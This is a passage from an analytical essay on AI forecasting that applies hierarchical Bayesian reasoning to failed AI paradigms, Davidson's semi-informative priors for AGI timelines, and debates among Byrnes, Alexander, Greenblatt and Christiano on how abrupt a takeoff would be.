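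For AI, each bag is a paradigm and each marble is a project that uses it. Suppose a hundred companies build expert systems and all are disappointed. If projects within a paradigm nearly always succeed or fail together, the last 99 failures add little evidence beyond the first. Similarly, when Kemp and colleagues simulated tribes whose members all had the same skin colour, seeing one member of a new tribe was almost as informative as seeing twenty. A hundred failed expert systems may therefore count as only about one failure in judging the next paradigm.

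Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, apply these models to science. A general theory generates specific ones, as the theory that two quantities have a straight-line relationship generates every particular line. Nobody can compare "some straight line" with the data directly. The data support it through the particular lines that fit:

P(evidence if the general theory is true) = the sum, over its specific theories, of P(specific theory if the general theory is true) × P(evidence if the specific theory is true)

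A method's failure counts more against a general theory when the theory relied more heavily on that method. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.8 to the general theory that some method will pass the automation threshold this century. If the theory is true, they give language models a probability of 0.6 of getting there first, symbolic programs 0.1 and something else 0.3. Then they learn that language models will never get there. The probability of this was 0.4 if the theory is true and 1 if no method will succeed, so the odds of the theory fall from 4 to 1.6, and its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.62. If symbolic programs had failed instead, its probability would have fallen only to 0.78.

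The chance that "something else" achieves recursive self-improvement first rises from 0.24 to 0.46 because the main alternative, language models, has failed. But this calculation assumes that their failure is no evidence about how hard the task is for other methods. If it suggests that the task is harder for them too, the chance should rise less, or even fall.

Hierarchical models also help with methods that nobody has invented yet. Philosophers have usually assigned a probability to a single "catch-all" for unknown theories, but Henderson and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to choose that probability. In their approach, the general theory includes rules for constructing specific theories, and these rules give even an unfamiliar theory a starting probability. They concede that this covers only new theories of a kind the general theory already allows. The record of earlier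 paradigms can therefore inform a guess about the next neural network design, but it is much less helpful for something unlike any computer program so far.

### Two failures and a third method

Suppose two paradigms have failed to pass the automation threshold and researchers are starting on a third. Someone who knows nothing else might begin with a uniform prior, which treats every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

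With *full pooling*, they assume that every paradigm has the same unknown chance of success. Two failures make the low values more plausible, and the average works out as

(successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2) = (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 1/4

This formula is Laplace's rule of succession. With *no pooling*, each paradigm's chance of success is unrelated to the others', so the third paradigm's chance stays at 1/2 however many others have failed.

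*Partial pooling* gives an answer in between. The simplest version gives full pooling and no pooling a probability of 0.5 each. Two failures have a probability of 1/3 with full pooling and 1/4 with no pooling, so the probability of full pooling rises to 0.57. The third paradigm's chance of success is then 0.57 × 1/4 + 0.43 × 1/2, or about 0.36.

| Paradigms that have failed | Full pooling | Partial pooling | No pooling |
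|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

After ten failures, partial pooling gives nearly the same answer as full pooling, because ten unrelated failures would be a remarkable coincidence. People can therefore learn how much to pool from the results, as Henderson and colleagues note. But two failures raise the probability of full pooling only from 0.5 to 0.57, and AI has had too few paradigms for people to learn much more than that.

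Starting at 1/2 is also generous. Someone who expected only one paradigm in ten to succeed, and held that view about as loosely, would learn little from two failures because they already expected most methods to fail. Even with full pooling, their estimate would fall only from 1/10 to 1/12.

### What the failures had in common

With so few cases, we have to decide how much to pool them mainly by looking at why the methods failed. Biologists similarly study nerve cells in sea slugs to learn about people. Henderson and colleagues explain that such findings plausibly carry over because animals share many genetic and molecular mechanisms. Failures of AI methods likewise carry over to the next method if it shares whatever caused them.

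Scarce computing power is one possible shared cause of the early failures, since symbolic programs and neural networks both had to run on the weak computers of 1970. But this counts against a later method only if computing power is still scarce, and computers are now vastly faster. If weak computers were the whole explanation, we could infer almost nothing about language models from the early failures.

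Researchers may also keep underestimating how hard intelligence is. They may mistake an impressive demonstration for a large part of the progress needed, as people did with the translation program of 1954. Faster computers don't correct this error in judgment. If this explanation is right, past failures are stronger evidence against the next predicted date than against the next method. Someone who has seen several confident dates pass should add years to the next one, even if the new method has nothing technical in common with the old.

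Some causes of failure affect only one group of methods. Early machine translation and expert systems both depended on people writing down knowledge by hand, so their failures should be strong evidence against a third method that does the same, but only weak evidence against one that learns from data. The two failures may even be so closely related that they should count as a single piece of evidence.

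Simply counting failed paradigms can be misleading. A count in 1975 would have included neural networks, though hardly anyone had tried networks with many layers. Paradigms described as failed often just haven't succeeded yet, and in some cases people stopped working on them.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) used a similar approach to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. AI might pass the automation threshold before AGI arrives, because AI research is only one kind of cognitive task. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began. Each year they hear only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI.

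Davidson starts with Laplace's rule and treats each year as a trial. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failing in all sixteen years from 2020 to 2036 is 65/81, which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

The rule has two problems. It implies that researchers had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance in their first ten. Its answers also depend on the length of a trial. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99 percent, though nothing about AI has changed.

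To fix this, Davidson replaces the starting value of 1/2 with a *first-trial probability*, the chance that the very first trial succeeds. If this is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures

chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here *v* is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly someone holds their initial opinion. A smaller *v* makes the chance fall faster with each failure. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson usually keeps *v* at 1.

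To estimate the first-trial probability, Davidson looked at comparable efforts. Scientific fields took a median of 75 years to achieve the 11 ambitious goals on one list, but the list leaves out failures. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Technologies that transform work and society have been so rare that the yearly chance of AGI should probably be below 1 in 130. Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak and settles on 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

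If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300, 64 failures lower it by only 18 percent, to 1/364, which gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. The same failures would lower a starting chance of 1/100 by 39 percent and one of 1/1000 by 6 percent. Past failures therefore lower estimates most for people who expected quick success. Sceptics who gave AGI a 1 percent chance by 2036 could not base this on the failures, and must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take many centuries.

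Davidson then changes what counts as a trial. The central estimate for 2036 rises to 8 percent when a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total research effort so far, and to 15 percent when it is a 1 percent increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Research effort and computing power were both growing fast, so many more trials would occur before 2036.

The final forecast combines several of these rules. Davidson gives each a starting weight, then reduces the weight of those that assigned a high probability to AGI by 2020. This weighting adds an upper level like the one in a hierarchical model. For example, suppose three rules start with equal weight and have first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, with each year counting as one trial. After 64 years without AGI, their weights are about 7, 36 and 56 percent. Davidson also allows for the possibility that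 AGI is impossible. If that possibility starts at 20 percent and the alternative is a rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same 64 failures raise it only to 23 percent.

Davidson's overall estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1 to 18 percent. It fell to 4.6 percent assuming nobody would build AGI by 2025. These figures are now outdated because Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about what AI systems can do. Someone who came out of isolation in December 2026 would learn far more from what language models can do than from the number of years that had passed without AGI.

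Davidson also shows how odd it can be not to pool evidence. Suppose AGI requires 1,000 separate abilities and researchers have achieved 997. If the difficulty of each ability is unrelated to the others, the 997 successes are no reason to expect the other three soon. Laplace's rule, applied to each of the three, would put the chance of achieving them all by 2036 below 1 percent. Hardly anyone would reason this way about successes, but people do so about failures when they dismiss every earlier one because the new method is different.

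### What counts as a trial

The two AI winters can look like overwhelming evidence or almost none, depending on the unit used to count failed trials. The table uses Davidson's figures to estimate what share of the failed trials up to 2020 had happened by the end of 1989, when the second winter was under way. The estimate assumes steady growth in research effort and computing power.

| What counts as one trial | Share of failures by the end of 1989 |
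|---|---|
| A paradigm (symbolic programs, expert systems) | All |
| A calendar year since 1956 | 53 percent |
| A 1 percent increase in research effort or computing power since 1956 | About 53 percent |
| A fixed amount of research effort | About 4 percent |
| A fixed amount of computing power | Less than a hundred-millionth |
| A 1 percent increase in computing power, once it is enough to imitate a brain | None |

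In the table, the weakness of early computers is a reason to largely dismiss the early failures only under some ways of counting computing power. By Davidson's figures, the largest computation grew by a factor of about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> between 1956 and 2020, or roughly 59 doublings. If each doubling has an equal chance of success, the doublings of the 1960s count as much as those of the 2010s, and failure since 1956 lowers the forecast more than it does when counting by calendar years.

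If each unit of computing power has the same chance of producing AGI, the early failures count for almost nothing, because nearly all the computing power has been used recently. Davidson rejects this method because it implies that AGI will almost certainly arrive within one or two particular tenfold increases in computing power, and nobody knows enough to be so precise.

The failures also drop out if the count of trials starts late. In one version, Davidson supposes that developers could not have built AGI before they could afford to run something like a human brain for two weeks while fixing its faults. That takes about 10<sup>21</sup> calculations, far beyond any computer of the 1980s. Nothing before that point counts as a trial, so neither AI winter counts as a failure.

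Choosing what to count as a trial therefore requires an assumption about why earlier attempts failed. Someone who starts the count at 10<sup>21</sup> calculations has assumed that any method would have failed on weaker computers, and someone who counts paradigms has assumed that the ideas caused the failures. History partly supports both assumptions. Neural networks did far better once they had more data and computing power, so their early failures deserve little weight. Adding more knowledge to hand-written translation rules did not improve them as researchers had hoped, so that failure counts against the idea.

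A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of Davidson's report, doubts that a "first trial" is clearly defined and concludes that a probability for it is useless. Davidson has a good answer to part of this objection. If we choose the first-trial probability so that the first 20 years have, say, a 10 percent chance of success, it makes no difference whether we divide those years into months or days.

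That answer doesn't help us choose whether to count trials in years, researchers, computing power or paradigms. Davidson's central estimates differ almost fourfold between years and computing power. The first-trial probability matters even more, since raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 increases the year-based forecast from 1.5 to 9 percent. Averaging over several definitions of a trial, as Davidson does, at least makes the disagreement visible. Anyone who counts only one of these quantities should explain why a lack of it caused the failures.

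### From the arrival claim to the feedback claim

All of these calculations are about whether and when AI reaches some level of ability, so they bear mainly on the arrival claim. None of the failed paradigms tested the feedback claim, and more failures of the same kind wouldn't test it either.

They can still affect it through shared causes. In the earlier example of a forecast with a fixed date, the current paradigm had a 0.6 chance of passing the threshold in time, another method had a 0.15 chance if it did not, and the feedback claim had a probability of 0.5. Suppose those figures average over two equally likely situations:

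| | Good research ideas are plentiful | Good research ideas are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm passes in time | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Another method passes in time | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Feedback claim is true | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the current paradigm fails, the probability that ideas are plentiful falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The other method's chance then falls by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10. The probability of the feedback claim falls by only a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45, because a shortage of ideas would also slow automated researchers but would not settle whether progress accelerates. The chance of an explosion by the date is then about 0.05, compared with 0.075 when the two methods' chances were unrelated.

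If the current paradigm succeeds instead, the probability that ideas are plentiful rises to 0.67. That raises the other method's chance of success to 0.18 and the probability of the feedback claim to 0.53.

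## Whether a shortfall of language models would make takeoff slower or more abrupt

So far the calculations have covered only whether the next method passes the automation threshold, but the method could also affect how fast AI improves afterwards. If language models fall short, it is unclear how that should change expectations about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff could be slower because the fastest-moving method has failed, or more abrupt because a more powerful method might appear with little warning. It could also be much the same if another method continues the trend.

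### An undiscovered learning algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) believes that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. He expects superintelligence to come instead from AI that learns much as the human brain does. Once that kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks researchers will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to make it superintelligent, and will finish within about two years. By his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which language models drive an intelligence explosion.

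Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. He describes it as a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing and is repeated in about 100 million similar units of roughly six layers each. The genome is too small to hold a very complicated design, and the brain has changed only a little since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to survival on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and simulations based on those theories achieve very little.

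This resembles Chalmers's argument from evolution, but Byrnes adds that the algorithm is simple. The cortex is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple than that it exists, and even a simple algorithm can take a very long time to discover.

Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff because of how a brain-like system would learn. Language models imitate human writing, which made them useful early but, in his view, ties them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Until it could use language and do serious intellectual work, it would look unimpressive next to existing language models. By the time it could do something they could not, its developers would already have solved nearly all the problems on the way to superintelligence. He does not rule out that a single training run could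 take a system from unimpressive to superhuman.

He also guesses that training a brain-like system would take about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for leading language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train, which would be enough for about a thousand brain-like systems if he is right. A small group could then build one without a large data centre.

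Recursive self-improvement plays almost no part in this. Byrnes explains why with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. People who expect language models to cause an intelligence explosion think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that automated researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks that recalcitrance will be very low once someone has the right algorithm, so ordinary human effort will be enough. Most of the jump in capability would happen before such a system could do excellent AI research. He therefore accepts the abruptness claim without needing the feedback claim, and it would fit his expectations if language models fell short.

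### What could slow it down

Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a gradual takeoff to name a cause of delay that would let the new method do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for defending gradual takeoff, has argued that before AI reached human level, developers would use extra speed, scale and copying to make up for whatever it still lacked. Byrnes replies that this can be true of some ingredients but not all, since at least one must be scarce enough to hold up the rest, and he can't think what it would be.

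In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the first version of a brain-like algorithm might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain uses in a lifetime to match top human experts. Greenblatt puts a human lifetime's worth of computing at about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, so a thousand times as much would have cost about $200 million. Only a rich company could have paid for that, and people would then need time to make the algorithm efficient or build more chips. Greenblatt expects someone to use a far larger cluster to automate much of AI research before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

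Greenblatt also thinks AlphaZero's rise was less sudden than it looks. He estimates that going from a skilled human Go player to a strongly superhuman one, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations of human skill, took 30 to 300 times more computing power. He expects future AI near the level of top humans to gain only 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the same gain would take about 40,000 times more computing power.

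How much this delays takeoff depends on how much compute the first working version needs. If it needs what Byrnes estimates for brain-like AI, a 40,000-fold increase would reach only about 40 times what GPT-4 used, which large data centres could supply quickly. If it is the inefficient first version Greenblatt describes, the same increase would take far more compute than developers could afford soon. Byrnes and Greenblatt therefore disagree about abruptness largely because they disagree about how efficient the first working version would be. Byrnes expects researchers to fix most of the inefficiency while they are still working at small scale, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that could take weeks. That is plausible for obvious waste, but some inefficiencies show up only in large systems.

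Another commenter argues that evolution improves brains through small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate innovations, perhaps twenty. An AI with only some of them would still work, but less well, and researchers might need years to find the rest. Byrnes answers that his estimate covers only the period after the first impressive result, and that most of the innovations would have to be in place before then.

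His answer depends on how capable language models are when they stall. The better they are, the longer a new method will lag behind them, and the less warning people will have before it overtakes them. But if language models are already close to the best human researchers, the step from the best existing AI to superintelligence is also smaller. If they stall at a lower level, a larger abrupt jump is possible, but people would also be more likely to notice the new method while it was still weak.

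*AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, which Byrnes wrote in 2023, predicted that language models would "plateau" before they could transform the world. He withdrew the word in June 2026, pointing out that chess programs will never take over the world even though they keep improving, with each new version of Stockfish easily beating the last. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that matter a great deal. This makes his prediction harder to refute, because scores could rise for years without counting against it. But *Foom & Doom 1* does offer one test, predicting that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

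The other addition concerns the rate-limiter. If language models improved through thousands of small discoveries about algorithms, a brain-like method might need just as many. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that they did not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that better algorithms make training about four times more efficient each year, which Byrnes takes to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes puts the gain from improving the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the transformer itself and well-chosen settings, at about tenfold. He attributes much of the rest to better data, to work that merely keeps larger clusters of chips running well, and to counting the same gain twice. (If he is right, estimates of the returns parameter *r*, which measures how much research effort improves AI software, are too high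 where they rely on the larger figures.)

Byrnes's best example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at a 600th of the training cost. He suggests that this combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from running it more efficiently and 8 from better data. The last three multiply to 100, a large gain over seven years. He would leave out the gain from data, because a brain-like system would not depend on it, but the algorithm and efficiency gains still give a factor of 12.5. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* that cites this analysis. The analysis weakens one reason to expect a slow climb, but he concedes that a comparison with language models is not very strong evidence either way.

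### The same trend by another method

Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, draws almost the opposite conclusion about what would happen if language models stalled. He thinks a new paradigm would most likely start where they stopped and improve at the same rate. AI companies have little reason to risk money on alternatives while language models still improve with scale. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried the proposals they already had, before progress resumed. On this view, the best forecast would be to extend the current trend, whether or not language models can sustain it.

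When the transformer replaced older network designs, AI progress continued without an overnight jump to superhuman AI. But a change of method can also change the rate of progress. Byrnes notes that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it largely replaced, grew as developers used more computing power. If a new method's advantage over current ones grew in the same way, progress would move further and further ahead of the old trend.

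Alexander's argument that the delay would be short also weakens his argument that the rate would stay the same. He says that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They would not have to do so again, because the data centres already exist, so a new method could go from small experiments to enormous training runs in months.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that several newer network designs match the transformer but do not clearly beat it. This is some evidence against the existence of a much better algorithm, because it suggests a limit that does not depend on the design's details. But all of these networks learn by predicting text, so the shared limit could come from the text. They are weaker evidence about systems that learn in some other way.

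### How long the wait might be

Alexander estimates when the next paradigm will arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an equally important advance, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects to wait about sixteen years, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within five.

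These numbers follow from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one advance and the next. Suppose the last advance was *a* years ago. If the remaining wait is longer than *t* years, the gap is longer than *a* + *t*, so the fraction of it that has already passed is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). Since every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely,

P(wait longer than *t*) = *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

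This equals 1/2 when *t* is *a*, so the median wait is *a*. It equals 3/4 when *t* is *a*/3, so there is a 25 percent chance that the wait is shorter than *a*/3. The table applies the rule to four of the advances on Alexander's list.

| Last advance of this size | Years ago | 25 percent chance within | 50 percent chance within | 75 percent chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
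| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The answer depends almost entirely on which row is used, and the rule is no help in choosing one. If the missing piece is the brain's learning algorithm, 2017 may be the wrong starting year, because people have been looking for that algorithm without success for decades.

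The rule is also a continuous version of Laplace's rule of succession, so it shares the fault Davidson found there. One year after the transformer appeared, it would have given a 50 percent chance of an equally large advance within another year. In 1970, three years after the multi-layer network, it would have given only a 7 percent chance of the forty-year wait that followed. Davidson corrected this by starting with a lower chance of success. If the chance was 1 in 10 in the year after the transformer, then after nine years without an equally large advance, the median remaining wait is 18 years and there is a 25 percent chance of an advance within 6. Both periods are twice as long as Alexander's.

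An advance as important as the transformer might not be enough for human-level AI. If half of such advances would be enough, the chance of getting a sufficient one within three years falls from 25 percent to about 12 percent. Alexander calls his figures an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI itself will increasingly help. Those are good reasons to shorten the estimate, but the rule's faults mostly make it underestimate the wait, so his figures are hard to see as an upper bound.

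Byrnes expects the next paradigm to take "probably 5 to 25 years". Alexander's rule, counted from the transformer, gives a 36 percent chance of less than 5 years and a 26 percent chance of more than 25. These forecasts overlap a great deal, and Byrnes and Alexander differ mainly about what happens once the new paradigm arrives. Greenblatt is more cautious about arrival, giving about a 20 percent chance of human-level AI within ten years if progress with language models fizzles. He doesn't go lower because researchers can now run many experiments with as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime.

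Greenblatt gave that figure in reply to another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who objected to people who expect human-level AI within a decade or so even if language models fizzle. The commenter argued that forecasts that short depend on the success of language models, and that without it there is no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within 5 or 10 years. After seeing Greenblatt's figure, the commenter was no longer sure that they disagreed. Other changes since language models appeared weaken the objection. The data centres, trained researchers and money would still exist for a time after a stall, and none of them existed on this scale in 2015.

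### Revenue as evidence about takeoff

Christiano has tried to use AI's earnings to test the two views of takeoff while language models are still improving. In his version of a slow takeoff, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth becomes explosive. He has also defined a slow takeoff as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one, so it is slow only relative to a fast takeoff. In a fast takeoff, AI earns much less beforehand, by his estimate anywhere from $10 million a year, about what a team of ten might make, to $10 trillion.

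Suppose someone who believes in a fast takeoff thinks it is equally likely to begin in each of the six tenfold steps in that range. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six steps have passed. This outcome had a probability of 2/3 under the fast view and 1 under the slow view, so the Bayes factor is 1 ÷ (2/3), or 3/2, in favour of a slow takeoff. If there is still no takeoff at $100 billion, four steps have passed and the factor is 3.

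| Yearly revenue reached without takeoff | Bayes factor for slow takeoff | Probability of slow takeoff, starting from 0.5 | Bayes factor if the range starts at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 0.75 | 2 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 0.86 | 4 |

Christiano estimated that general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, and revenue has since grown far beyond that. He acknowledged that until takeoff begins, the evidence can only favour the slow view. This is a legitimate feature of predictions about timing. If one person expects an event at midnight and another expects it at some random time before midnight, each hour without the event slightly favours the first person, and an early event would prove them wrong.

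Byrnes rejected the calculation because he had never predicted that revenue would stop at a random point. He doesn't regard language models as an early form of the AI that will take off, so his belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much revenue they will earn. He compared this belief to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict how quickly radioactive tritium decays. Nobody counts this as evidence against the law or takes the law to imply that all half-lives are equally likely.

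Byrnes therefore considers the revenue to be paradigm-specific evidence, which bears on language models but not on a brain-like method. He also thinks it had long been obvious that ordinary software could do at least $1 billion of work a year, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion. The last column of the table assumes that everyone expected at least $1 billion, in which case reaching it is no evidence, and the factor at $100 billion falls from 3 to 2.

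Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff must eventually account for other kinds of AI. If language models transform the world before the brain-like method appears, takeoff will already have happened, and it will have been gradual. Byrnes must therefore expect language models to fall short of transforming the world. He has compared their likely effect to that of the internet or the printing press. Christiano asked why $1 trillion a year should be possible and $10 trillion impossible, and suspected that Byrnes had assigned all the improbability to that one step.

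Byrnes is right about small amounts of revenue from language models, and Christiano is right about very large amounts. Revenue of $100 billion a year is weak evidence against an abrupt takeoff, because people with Byrnes's view could easily have expected that much. The evidence would become strong if language models began to do most of the world's intellectual work.

The two men also measure different things. Christiano asks how much AI changes the world before growth becomes explosive, and Byrnes asks how long one kind of AI takes to go from its first impressive result to superintelligence. Language models could earn trillions of dollars for ten years, and a brain-like system could then overtake them in six months. Christiano would call that a slow takeoff, but the abruptness claim would still be true, because it covers only the move from modestly to vastly superhuman AI.

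### Improvement at the pace of model releases

Some people expect language models to automate AI research completely and still not cause a takeoff. A language model can produce text perhaps a hundred times faster than a person can think, but it acquires deep new skills only when its developers train it again, which takes weeks or months. A system that could learn at a hundred times human speed would gain about two years of experience in a week, while a language model would gain nothing lasting until its next version. Recursive self-improvement would then happen, but slowly, because each cycle would take as long as a training run.

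On this view, language models could confirm the arrival claim but only weakly support the feedback claim, and an abrupt takeoff might not come until there was a method that learns continuously. Spending on language models would still make that takeoff more dangerous, because their data centres could run the new method as soon as someone found it.

This argument could be wrong in two ways. First, theoretical research needs few slow experiments, so models that think a hundred times faster might soon discover how to learn continuously, which would end the slow period. Second, developers could pool what many copies have learned. If a million copies each worked for a week and the next model trained on their results, it would learn from about 19,000 years of experience. Byrnes doubts that pooling would work for long. He expects the models to make mistakes, train on them and then build on them with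 growing confidence, so that each generation is worse than the last.

That danger is smallest where people or programs can check the results. They can catch errors in a computer proof or a piece of code before those errors pass into the next model. Misjudgements about which research directions are promising are much harder to filter out. AI research needs both technical skill and judgement, so slow self-improvement is most plausible if judgement turns out to be the skill in short supply.

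### The Riemann hypothesis as an example

One objection to Byrnes is that, with so much money at stake, someone would already have found a much better method if it existed. Byrnes admits that such late discoveries are rare in very profitable fields, but he gives examples of ideas that people could have had much sooner, such as wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers that nobody has proved despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that the proof might still be elegant, because mathematicians often work for a long time to find an argument that looks simple afterwards.

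The example went out of date seventeen months later, in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that all the checks succeeded.

So far the proof looks complicated. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that one number theorist said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says the proof contains far more mathematics than he had imagined it would need. A short proof would have been a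 striking example of a simple idea that everyone had missed. As it is, the Riemann hypothesis fits at least as well with the opposite explanation, that hard problems stay unsolved because they need an enormous amount of work.

The first proof of a theorem is seldom the simplest, though. Rubinstein records that within five days a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Alpöge expects further large simplifications. He also says the work began with a new and simple idea in a much easier setting, which he and Claude then carried over to the real problem. So there may have been a missing insight after all, one that took a great deal of work to apply.

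The timing supports Byrnes in one respect, because it shows that a problem can stay unsolved for more than a century and then be solved within weeks once the right ideas are available. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a research version of Claude attempted the hypothesis in August 2026 and failed, although it made progress on a related problem. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz reports it, starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with the full proof on November 16, 41 days later.

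In another respect, the proof counts against Byrnes's prediction that people would find the next paradigm and that language models would help only as ordinary research tools do, like a software library or a search engine. No software library could have done what Claude did here. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work over a period of months and that current AI could not have managed it alone. That fairly describes how the work began, but Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A language model directed by an expert can now contribute ideas to problems that defeated generations of experts.

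The next paradigm is therefore somewhat more likely to come from language models, or with a lot of help from them, and a stall in their progress would probably be shorter. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of making AI better. But a new learning algorithm is harder to test than a proof. Lean can check immediately whether a step is valid, while an experiment on a small network may be a poor guide to how a large one would behave. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system does nothing impressive until it is almost finished, AI researchers would have few signs that they were getting closer.

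His central argument is unaffected, because it rests on the cortex's existence, which doesn't depend on whether the Riemann hypothesis has a simple proof. But "perhaps it is just hard to find" is now a weaker reason to expect a long wait, because AI can help with the search.

### Later but more abrupt

People who disagree about the effect of a shortfall are partly answering different questions. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that language models have a 0.6 chance of passing the automation threshold by a given date, and that another method has a 0.15 chance if they do not. Suppose also that a takeoff from language models would have a 0.3 chance of being abrupt. For a new method, someone undecided between Byrnes and Alexander might weight their views equally. If Byrnes's view implies a 0.9 chance of an abrupt takeoff and Alexander's implies a 0.3 chance, the average is 0.6.

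Before any shortfall is known, the chance of an abrupt takeoff from AI that passes the threshold by the date is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.6, or about 0.22. If language models fall short, it drops to 0.15 × 0.6, or 0.09. Without a deadline, a shortfall can raise the chance instead. Suppose some other method would eventually pass the threshold with probability 0.9 if language models never did. The chance of an abrupt takeoff is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.40, and it rises to 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, if language models fail for good.

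| | Before | Language models fall short | Language models succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt takeoff from AI that passes by the date | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Abrupt takeoff eventually | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

In the last column, the success of language models somewhat lowers the probability of an abrupt takeoff eventually for someone who gives Byrnes's view a weight of 0.5, even though it raises the probability of one soon. The effect is smaller for someone who gives his view a weight of 0.1. They would start with a probability of 0.31 for an abrupt takeoff eventually, and a complete failure of language models would raise it only to 0.32.

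## Estimates of the returns to AI research

The examples so far have given the feedback claim a starting probability of 0.5 for illustration. Economists and forecasters have tried to do better by measuring how much AI software improves for a given amount of research. Most of their data come from today's methods, so some of the measurements would be weak evidence about a different paradigm.

### The growth model

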